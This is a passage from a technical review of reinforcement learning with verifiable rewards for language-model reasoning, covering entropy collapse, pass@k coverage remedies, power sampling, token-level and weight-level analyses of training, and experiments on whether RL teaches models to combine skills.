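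The covariance formula fails for random rewards. It predicts constant entropy because these rewards have no relation to how likely a response is. But Chen, Li and colleagues found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping lowered entropy under random rewards. They also found that reducing entropy alone was not enough to improve performance. Falling entropy is better treated as a warning sign than as the cause of either the gains or the losses.

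### Do the remedies restore coverage?

The most direct remedy, which several teams have tried, is to reward pass@k instead of pass@1. This multiplies the usual gradient for each problem by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the model's pass@1 on that problem, which shifts training toward problems the model seldom solves. But it can't reinforce a solution that doesn't appear in any rollout.

Learning mainly from wrong answers avoids that limit, because a failed group still produces an update. In the simplified model above, pushing down a wrong response spreads its probability over all the others in proportion, so common solutions gain no ground on rare ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues combined this with a weighting based on pass@k in a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. It estimates from the number of correct rollouts how much each problem could still add to coverage, skips those that could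 add almost nothing, and gives correct rollouts only 0.3 times the usual weight. Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are:

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| Mainly from wrong answers, 20 passes | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Same, stopped after 5 passes | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
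| Same, skipping problems with 6 or more correct rollouts out of 8 | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Ordinary policy gradient training reduced pass@256 to 68.7% and 72.4%, so learning mainly from wrong answers prevented about half of the loss. Stopping early prevented most of the rest but lowered pass@1 by 2 to 3 points. The full method kept all the coverage on these tests but added almost none. On AIME 2025 it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. The experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so the effects may be larger or smaller in other settings.

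Attempts to keep entropy high have had mixed results. The simplest method is to add a bonus for it, but *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found the outcome very sensitive to the size of the bonus and the training data. Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, found that a bonus raised entropy but left the share of problems with no correct rollouts almost unchanged. Giving more weight to rare successes reduced that share and improved accuracy. Changing how the algorithm penalised failures did the same, even though it lowered entropy. The value of extra variety depends on whether it includes correct solutions.

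Cui's team instead restricted updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. The team summarized its results in *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for verl, an open-source training library. *Recipe* reports that the better of two versions raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2, compared with 47.2 for DAPO's higher clipping limit. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether coverage improved. *What Broke & Why* reports that the other version, Clip-Cov, slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it. In one run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated.

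Zhou's remedy keeps the trained model close to the base model only on problems where the base model fails all 8 trial attempts. The paper reports a pass@256 of 73.0% on Omni-MATH, compared with 69.1% for the base model and 68.3% for GRPO, but the doubts about its data apply here too. Methods that bring in outside solutions have more potential to increase coverage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 9.8 points in pass@256 from a curriculum with a little help from a teacher model.

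### When narrowing matters in use

Someone who asks a model for one answer benefits from higher pass@1 and wouldn't notice if a solution became rarer than one in a hundred. Majority voting doesn't change this much, because a correct answer that appears twice in 256 attempts will normally lose to a more common wrong one.

Narrowing matters when a program can pick the correct answer out of many attempts, for example by running code against tests or checking a formal proof. The base model can overtake the trained one within a few attempts. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the GRPO-trained model scored higher than the base model on MATH-500 with 4 attempts but lower with 8. A developer with a reliable checker and enough compute for repeated sampling may therefore do better with an earlier checkpoint, even if its pass@1 is a little lower.

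The narrowing also matters to developers who plan more reinforcement learning, because a small loss of coverage that users never notice could limit what later training can achieve.

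## Where in the model and its answers does the gain lie?

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's existing solutions more likely, better sampling from the base model might give the same gain without further training. Researchers have tried this, and it works much better on easy problems than hard ones. Others have looked for the smallest set of tokens, weights or internal features that accounts for the trained model's advantage.

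### Sampling the base model's likeliest responses

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a method called power sampling. It draws whole responses from the base model's distribution after raising every probability to a power $\alpha$:

$$\pi_{\text{pow}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=4$, the value they used, a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no verifier or training problems, so it tests whether the base model's most likely responses are also its best.

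Lowering the sampling temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens each token's probabilities without regard to what comes later. Suppose a model begins with step A 40% of the time and then always continues in the same way. The other 60% of the time it begins with step B and picks one of three equally likely continuations, so each complete response through B has a probability of 0.20. With $\alpha=2$, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$ and B a weight of $0.6^2=0.36$, so A's share falls to 31%. Power sampling weights complete responses, which gives A $0.4^2=0.16$ and B $3\times0.2^2=0.12$, so A's share rises to 57%. Power sampling therefore favours a step that leads to one likely solution over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

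Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two of them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and accepts the new version $y'$ in place of the old version $y$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}\,q(y\mid y')}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,q(y'\mid y)}\right)$$

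where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current version is $y$. After ten attempts at rewriting, the model adds another block, and the program repeats the procedure on the whole text so far. For responses of about 680 tokens, this takes 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and the multiplier grows with length.

Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had already undergone some fine-tuning. HumanEval is the set of programming problems that OpenAI introduced with Codex.

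| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on MATH-500 for both Qwen models. It did better than GRPO in programming, which the GRPO training had not included, and it kept Qwen2.5-Math-7B's coverage on MATH-500.

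However, low temperature alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19 points, compared with 25 for power sampling. The Phi comparison makes power sampling look better than it should, because GRPO barely changed that model's mathematics score and lowered its programming score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has also memorised much of MATH-500, which could make its most likely responses correct more often there than on new problems.

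Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried power sampling on harder problems. The team, mostly from the Chinese company Meituan, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 460 steps and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

On MATH-500, power sampling beat ordinary sampling by 2 to 4 points for three base models, between 18% and 27% of what training added. On AIME it brought no consistent gain:

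| Base model and exam | Ordinary sampling | Always the likeliest token | Power sampling | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so a method that favors likely text may produce more of it.

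More computation might have helped, because Zhang's team kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block but allowed responses more than twice as long, so each token had fewer chances to be revised. Better samplers are also possible. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026), for example, changes where the rewriting starts.

A more basic reason to expect trouble on hard problems is that power sampling favours likely responses, whereas reinforcement learning favours correct ones. If a model usually solves a problem, its likely responses are mostly correct. If it solves the problem one time in ten, its most likely responses may well be wrong, in which case sharpening lowers accuracy. The AIME result therefore suggests that the verifier supplied information about which solutions to prefer, and that the base model's own probabilities were a poor substitute. It doesn't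 show that the base model lacked the solutions.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

Zhang's team then used both models to generate each response. At each step, the program compared the two models' most likely tokens. If they differed, it used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model as usual.

When the trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, pass@1 reached 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the procedure recovered 107% of the gain for Qwen3-4B, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

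The 90.5% is less surprising than it looks, because if the program had also taken the base model's first choice wherever the two models agreed, it would have written exactly what the trained model writes when it always takes its own first choice. The 4% is more informative. The two models' first choices differed at only about one position in 25 in these responses, and letting the base model choose at random at the other positions did little harm.

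A few tokens can have a large effect because every token becomes part of the text that the model continues from. The base model generated 96% of the tokens in the joint responses, yet these responses averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The other 4% amounts to about 250 tokens per response.

One AIME 2025 problem asks for the number of integer pairs $(x,y)$, with both numbers between −100 and 100, that satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, which gives one family of 51 pairs and another of 67. The pair $(0,0)$ belongs to both, so the answer is 117. The base model never reached 117 in 16 attempts, though two ended with 118. In one response that the base and trained models wrote jointly, right after 51 and 67 were added to get 118, the base model's first choice for the next token was the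 start of a new section heading, but the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check that found the overlap, though it hadn't started one by itself.

The joint procedure also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. Using the trained model for 92% of whole responses and the base model for the rest gave only 61.5%, so the improvement came from mixing the models within a response. The procedure runs two models at every step, which makes it more a research tool than a practical method. But the result suggests that a model could gain the useful token choices without losing as much coverage as training often causes it to lose.

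### "Alright" and "Wait"

Every joint response began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this word contributed by itself and whether simple rules could replace the later choices.

| How the response was written | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, first word "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Same, with the base model's first choice wherever the two models differ | 14.7 | 36.7 |
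| Joint procedure | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |
| Base model, "Wait" forced by a rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |

The one word recovered 35% of the gain, perhaps partly by correcting a bad start. In 43% of the joint responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat format instead of answering. Zhang and colleagues also cite Sophie Wang and others, who found that short openings drawn from a model's training data can recover much of the gain.

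The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's first choice at the same positions added only 1.5, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's choice of token, not just from avoiding a random one.

Some of those later choices were "Wait", which the trained model wrote 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times. One of the team's rules forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever it started a new section right after a formula, which cut accuracy by more than half. Another rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. All 282 responses with six or more forced "Wait"s were wrong, although the trained model used nearly that many and benefited. A forced "Wait" can interrupt reasoning that was going well.

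This is close to the direct test of reflective words that the early studies of R1-Zero lacked. It shows that adding more of them is not enough, though they may still help in the right place. The team did not try keeping only the trained model's reflective tokens, at the positions where it produced them, which would have tested this. Such words were a small part of the difference. In 38 successful joint responses to problems that the base model had always missed, 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were opening, pausing or "re-" tokens.

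Even a well-placed "Wait" does not always lead to the right answer. In a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the diagonals lay along the axes. The trained model's "Wait" led it to rightly question this assumption, but it then kept the assumption and got the wrong answer.

### Which tokens carry the learning?

Most tokens in a chain of thought involve no real decision. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured entropy at more than a million positions in responses from Qwen3-8B in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. It was below 0.01 at half of them and above 0.672 at a fifth. Low-entropy tokens usually finish a word or a formula, while high-entropy tokens, such as "however", "suppose" and "since", often determine how the argument continues. The researchers call these high-entropy tokens forking tokens. The trained model's 4% may therefore make up a much larger share of the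 decisions than of the text.

Wang and colleagues then trained models with DAPO but used only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy in each update. This did as well as normal training for the smallest model and better for the larger ones:

| Base model | AIME 2025, learning from all tokens | AIME 2025, learning from the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 42.9 |
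| Qwen3-32B | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on the other four fifths of the tokens worked much worse. Training on forking tokens can still change the model's predictions elsewhere, because the model uses the same parameters for every token. The better runs also produced longer responses, which may explain some of their advantage. Wang's team found a similar pattern with Llama-3.1-8B but considered it less convincing, because that model scored poorly either way.

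Training mostly preserved which positions had the highest entropy. After 1,360 steps, 87% of them were the same for the trained Qwen3-14B as for its base model. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's entropy also predicts well where training changed the probabilities most. Given one heavily changed position and one other, the heavily changed one has higher entropy about 95% of the time. But the base model's entropy does not indicate which token to choose at these positions, and concentrating power sampling on high-entropy positions gave an AIME score of 9.8%, no better than ordinary sampling.

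The drop in a token's probability after training identifies the important tokens more precisely than entropy does. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, also replaced some of a base model's tokens with a trained model's. When the replaced tokens were ones that training had made much less likely, replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to match the trained model's AIME 2024 accuracy. Choosing positions by entropy took clearly more replacements.

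The team also offers a reason why the changes are sparse. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If it samples a token with probability $p$, the total size of the update to those scores is

$$2\,|w|\,(1-p)$$

where $w$ is the advantage times the probability ratio. For a token with probability 0.99 this is $0.02\,|w|$, and for one with probability 0.10 it is $1.8\,|w|$, or 90 times as much. Unlikely tokens that the model happens to sample therefore receive the largest updates. When the team prevented Qwen2.5-Math-7B from sampling its least likely tokens during training, the model improved much less.

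### Learning when to use a skill

Zhang's experiments suggest that training supplies the choice of token. By contrast, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that the base model already has the reasoning skills and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches it when to use them.

Their evidence comes from activations, the numbers that a network computes in each layer as it processes text. They sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations with a few features at a time. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that pushes the base model toward that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model then wrote the responses. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning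 model's activations determined which vector to add.

The table shows MATH-500 scores for three reasoning models that developers built from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
| QwQ | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 |

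Over three mathematics tests, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for four distilled ones. In the first group, it acted on only 5% to 12% of tokens. In the two models the team checked, choosing the vector at random closed less than 30% of the gap, and vectors pointing in random directions lowered performance below the base model's. The difference between the two groups fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation widened coverage while reinforcement learning did not.

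The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the reasoning model in Venhoff's procedure determines both when to intervene and what kind of step to take. Venhoff's "when" therefore includes much of the choice that Zhang's team attributes to training.

However, Venhoff and colleagues trained the steering vectors to predict the reasoning model's next token, so the vectors may carry some of what that model had learned as well as the base model's own skills. Some starting scores also look too low. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5% and the 7-billion-parameter one 71.5%, which suggests that the prompt or the answer format lowered the larger model's score. Steering may have helped partly by correcting this problem. The low figure for distilled models could mean that simple vectors describe their skills badly, as the researchers acknowledge.

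### Changes in the weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten released models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 4% and 32% of the weights had changed. In R1-Zero, 14% differed from those in DeepSeek-V3-Base. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, had changed 85% to 94% of the weights in the models the paper examined.

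The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers, so the gain does not come from one part of the network. When the team repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the resulting models were almost identical to those from the first runs and performed at least as well on average. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct responses also changed few weights. The likely reason is that training on text close to what a model already writes requires only small adjustments.

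Part of the pattern comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in this format. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of 0.000001, which makes a typical step far too small to change the stored weight. Training programs can keep a more precise copy in which small steps add up, but the bfloat16 weight changes only once their total is large enough.

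*The Path Not Taken* (2025) confirms that most of the apparent sparsity disappears at higher precision. It also finds that the larger changes occur in similar places across training runs, datasets and algorithms, which rounding alone would not explain. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the share of changed weights grows as training continues, while accuracy goes up and down.

"86% unchanged" therefore means that most changes were too small to register, and it is a poor measure of how much the model learned. Small changes in many weights can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the response can then differ.

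### Changes in internal features

Features are easier to interpret than single weights. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from a model before, during and after reinforcement learning, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned.

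The features that grew stronger responded mainly to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Those that grew weaker responded to the people, objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. About 86% of the strengthening took place in the first 50 steps, and the changes were largest in the last layers.

The team added these features to the starting model's activations to test whether they caused the improvement. It counted correct answers in two ways because the training reward required the answer to be inside a tag or box.

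| Model | Correct and in the required format (%) | Correct in any format (%) | In the required format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Same, with the features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Du and colleagues say that steering recovers around 80% of the performance gain, but most of that gain came from learning the answer format. Training raised accuracy by 12.5 points when answers had to be in the required format, but by only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error, when any format was accepted. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy in any format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% at the start, and nearly every answer was in the required format. In a short experiment on a small model, learning the format can therefore look like the whole effect of training.

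The team also found a set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, but strengthening them in the base model added only about 6 points, compared with 34 from training. The features stayed active while the trained model wrote but faded in the base model. A fixed addition to the activations may not be able to reproduce a process that must continue through a whole solution.

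The method could miss important changes, because the autoencoder leaves about half of the variation in the activations unexplained. The main measurements also come from the last token of the prompt, where the activations may reflect how the response will begin more than how the model will solve the problem.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes in the reasoning steps. They took correct GSM8K solutions by OLMo-2-1B and planted arithmetic mistakes, for example by adding 3 to a number. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell the faulty solutions from the originals, and repeated this for 13 versions of the model saved during reinforcement learning. Given one faulty and one correct solution, the probe for the added 3 picked out the faulty one between 80% and 84% of the time for every version,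 with no clear trend. A probe trained to tell early versions from late ones did little better than chance at the reasoning steps but scored 93% at the answer.

So this model's internal signal of an arithmetic mistake did not become noticeably clearer, but there was little improvement to explain, since pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. The model could also have become better at acting on the signal without any change in the signal itself, because a probe shows only that information is present. The earliest version that Bangera and Gupta tested had already received 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and in Du's experiments most of the change in features occurred well before that point.

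## When does reinforcement learning produce abilities the base model lacked?

Public mathematics tests are poorly suited to detecting new abilities, because base models can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts, and outsiders rarely know what text the models learned from. Several teams have therefore invented tasks and controlled which skills a model had before reinforcement learning began. In some of these experiments, the trained model solved problems that its starting model rarely solved even in a thousand attempts, while in other, similar experiments training added no new abilities. The outcome seems to depend mostly on whether the starting model has the component skills and at least occasionally solves a training problem.

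### Learning to combine invented functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) reports the clearest positive result. Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so a model could not have learned from web pages what they do. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated letters, so it turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". If another function then reverses the string, the result is "saehit".

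The team first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. They gave the model a function's code and an input string, and it worked out the output through reasoning. They kept the correct responses, deleted the code from the prompts so that the model had to remember what each function name meant, and fine-tuned it on about 116,000 of these examples.

The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that gave only the functions' names. One copy of the model trained on single functions, another on pairs such as func_2 applied to the output of func_16, and a third on a mixture of the two. The verifier checked only the final string. The team drew the training pairs from one group of functions and the test problems from another, so the model couldn't succeed by remembering particular pairs.

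For comparison, the team also trained the model by imitation on the same pairs. They repeatedly had the model write responses and fine-tuned it on the correct ones.

| Training after the model had learned the single functions | Accuracy on two functions (%) | Accuracy on three functions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| Imitation of its own correct responses to pairs | 15 | At most 2.6 |
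| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Training on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on problems with four functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised on more than two. With five functions, its lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, whereas Yue's team found that the lead shrank with more attempts on public tests. The lead also shrank on problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could already solve given enough attempts.

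The model trained only on single functions had not learned to combine them. It applied single functions correctly about 90% of the time, so it would have solved about $0.9^3=73\%$ of the problems with three functions if they required no other skill, but it solved almost none. When the team used another language model to classify the mistakes, most of the responses either ignored the combination or misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model never ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

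The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number game from Gandhi's experiments. The team fine-tuned a model on the basics of both tasks, then used reinforcement learning only on strings. Its accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. When the string training used only single functions, accuracy was about 20%. A model that had learned to combine strings but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely at the game.

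The skill may not have been entirely new. Llama's pretraining data must have included code with nested functions. Fine-tuning on 116,000 examples with one function each may have taught the model to stop after one function. If so, reinforcement learning partly restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. Testing the original model on combined functions, with their code in the prompt, would help settle this.

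### Better steps can look like a new skill

A model can gain a practically new ability just by getting better at steps it already knows, as the earlier example of a 20-step task showed. If a task has eight independent steps, raising the accuracy of each from 50% to 90% raises the chance of solving the whole task from $0.5^8=0.4\%$ to $0.9^8=43\%$.

The base model has a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a researcher who measures pass@1,024 will conclude that training made an existing solution more likely, while a user who tries the problem a few times will see a new ability.

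Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that a model lacks an ability if it fails despite extensive sampling, even if it can do every step. To test whether gains on single steps multiply over several steps, they trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems. In one of them, a move is a direction and a distance in base 7, with the letters a to g for the digits 0 to 6. FWD (ad) plus BACK (ef) means $3-33=-30$, so the answer is BACK (ec). The test problems required two to five operations, and none of them appeared in training.

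The starting models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After 100 training steps of GRPO, the trained models solved 22.6% of them at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps of a problem also predicted its accuracy on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Zero successes in 128 attempts is fairly weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 128 about 8% of the time. The average training reward also started near zero, even though every training problem had just one operation, so the models may have had to learn the answer format as well as the algebra. Along with the gains, Llama and Gemma became worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

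In this experiment, practice on single steps was enough to improve performance on longer problems, but in Yuan's it was not. This is probably because the models here could already carry a running result through a calculation, so their main obstacle was errors in individual steps. Yuan's model could already do the steps but usually didn't combine them, a problem that improving the steps can't fix.

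### Practising skills separately

Other studies support Yuan's finding that separate practice is often not enough. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate 40 kinds of mathematics problems, each built around one method. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of skills, always in separate problems. For example, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, and was then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

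The separate skills improved, sometimes greatly. Accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose from 13% by nearly 70 percentage points. But accuracy on most problems that combined skills rose by about 6 points or less, and accuracy on the polynomial problems did not improve. The two best combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing one of the skills with a related one reduced these gains.

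Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that no problem in this training rewarded the model for combining skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* by directly comparing practice on separate skills with practice on combined ones. Their tasks involved data structures, the ways programs organise information. For example, a single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might go on to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3].

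One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on single operations and another on sequences, for the same number of steps. Training on single operations helped a little with sequences of insertions and hardly at all with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and kept or raised accuracy on single operations. OLMo and Llama models showed the same asymmetry on mixed sequences, as did Qwen in a small trial on requests that required one or more calls to software tools.

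The gap was widest on problems whose solutions split into branches that later merge. Every model was nearly perfect on the single steps. As the problems grew, the accuracy of the model trained on single steps soon dropped to almost zero. The model trained on whole problems did much better, though its accuracy also declined sharply.

He's team also gives a mathematical reason for the asymmetry. Let $\epsilon$ be a model's error rate on the single operations it trained on. For a problem with $T$ operations,

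$$\Pr[\text{wrong final answer}]\le C_T\,\epsilon$$

where $C_T$ measures how poorly the training covered the situations that arise during a full solution. It is at least $T$. With perfect coverage, an error rate of 1% guarantees that the model fails at most 20% of problems with 20 operations. But if one situation is ten times as common in full solutions as it was in training, $C_T$ is at least 200, and the formula guarantees nothing. Transfer in the other direction is easier because every sequence begins with a single operation, and a model that usually gets the whole sequence right must usually get that one right too. The formula only limits how badly a model can do, so it allows for cases like Wang's, in which practice on single steps was enough.

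### Problems that need a different method

*OMEGA* also tested whether a model could drop a familiar method when it stopped working. In one group of training problems, the model could find the roots of a polynomial by listing the possible fractions and trying them. The test included equations such as

$$x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0$$

which has no such root. Substituting $x=t-2/t$ turns the left side into $t^5-32/t^5-4$, so the equation becomes a quadratic in $t^5$ with solutions 8 and −4. A solver who doesn't think of the substitution gets nowhere by trying fractions.

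After training, accuracy on most tests of this kind stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points on one group of problems, but Sun and colleagues read the responses and found that the model was still using the old method and succeeding only on the simpler cases. On problems about the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy on the familiar type by 56 points but lowered it on the unfamiliar type from 70% to 40%. The model had evidently learned to rely on a method that suited only the training problems.

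This is good evidence that new methods don't appear as a by-product of practising old ones. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't find them, because the old method earned full reward on every training problem, so switching to another couldn't have earned more. A fairer test would be to train the model on problems that require the substitution. But with starting accuracy near zero, few rollouts would earn a reward, and this training might fail too.

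### When training does not teach combination

The result in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) is the hardest to reconcile with Yuan's. The paper uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which 11 counts as 0, 12 as 1 and so on, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and applies a list of operations, which suits working forward. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and must find the starting number, which suits working backward.

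The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions to problems with two to five operations. Some copies saw only forward solutions, some only backward ones and some both. GRPO then trained them either on problems of the same length or on problems with six to nine operations. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems:

| Solutions shown before reinforcement learning | Before (%) | After training on 2–5 operations (%) | After training on 6–9 operations (%) |
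|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

At first, the model fine-tuned on both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to work forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems. The other models never learned the method missing from their fine-tuning examples. The forward-only model solved 10.7% of the long inversion problems before reinforcement learning and 11.0% afterwards. Training on harder problems improved a method the model already had. For example, the backward-only model's score on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. Training on problems as easy as the fine-tuning examples brought no such improvement.

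The researchers then gave the model chains of problems in which each part depends on the previous answer. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts if the fine-tuning examples had included chains of two. Without such examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this is in tension with Yuan's result.

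The difficulty of the training problems may explain the conflict. Yuan's model practised on pairs, which it could already solve occasionally, so some of its rollouts earned a reward. Krishnamurthy's team trained on chains of three to five parts, and a small model that had never seen a chain probably solved too few of them to learn anything. The team didn't try reinforcement learning on two-part chains, which would be the closest match to Yuan's experiment. Krishnamurthy's model was also smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters to Yuan's 8 billion, and a larger model may have learned more about combining steps in pretraining.

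### Reassembling solutions in Countdown

Countdown puzzles show in more detail what a model can combine, because each solution has a definite shape. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles.

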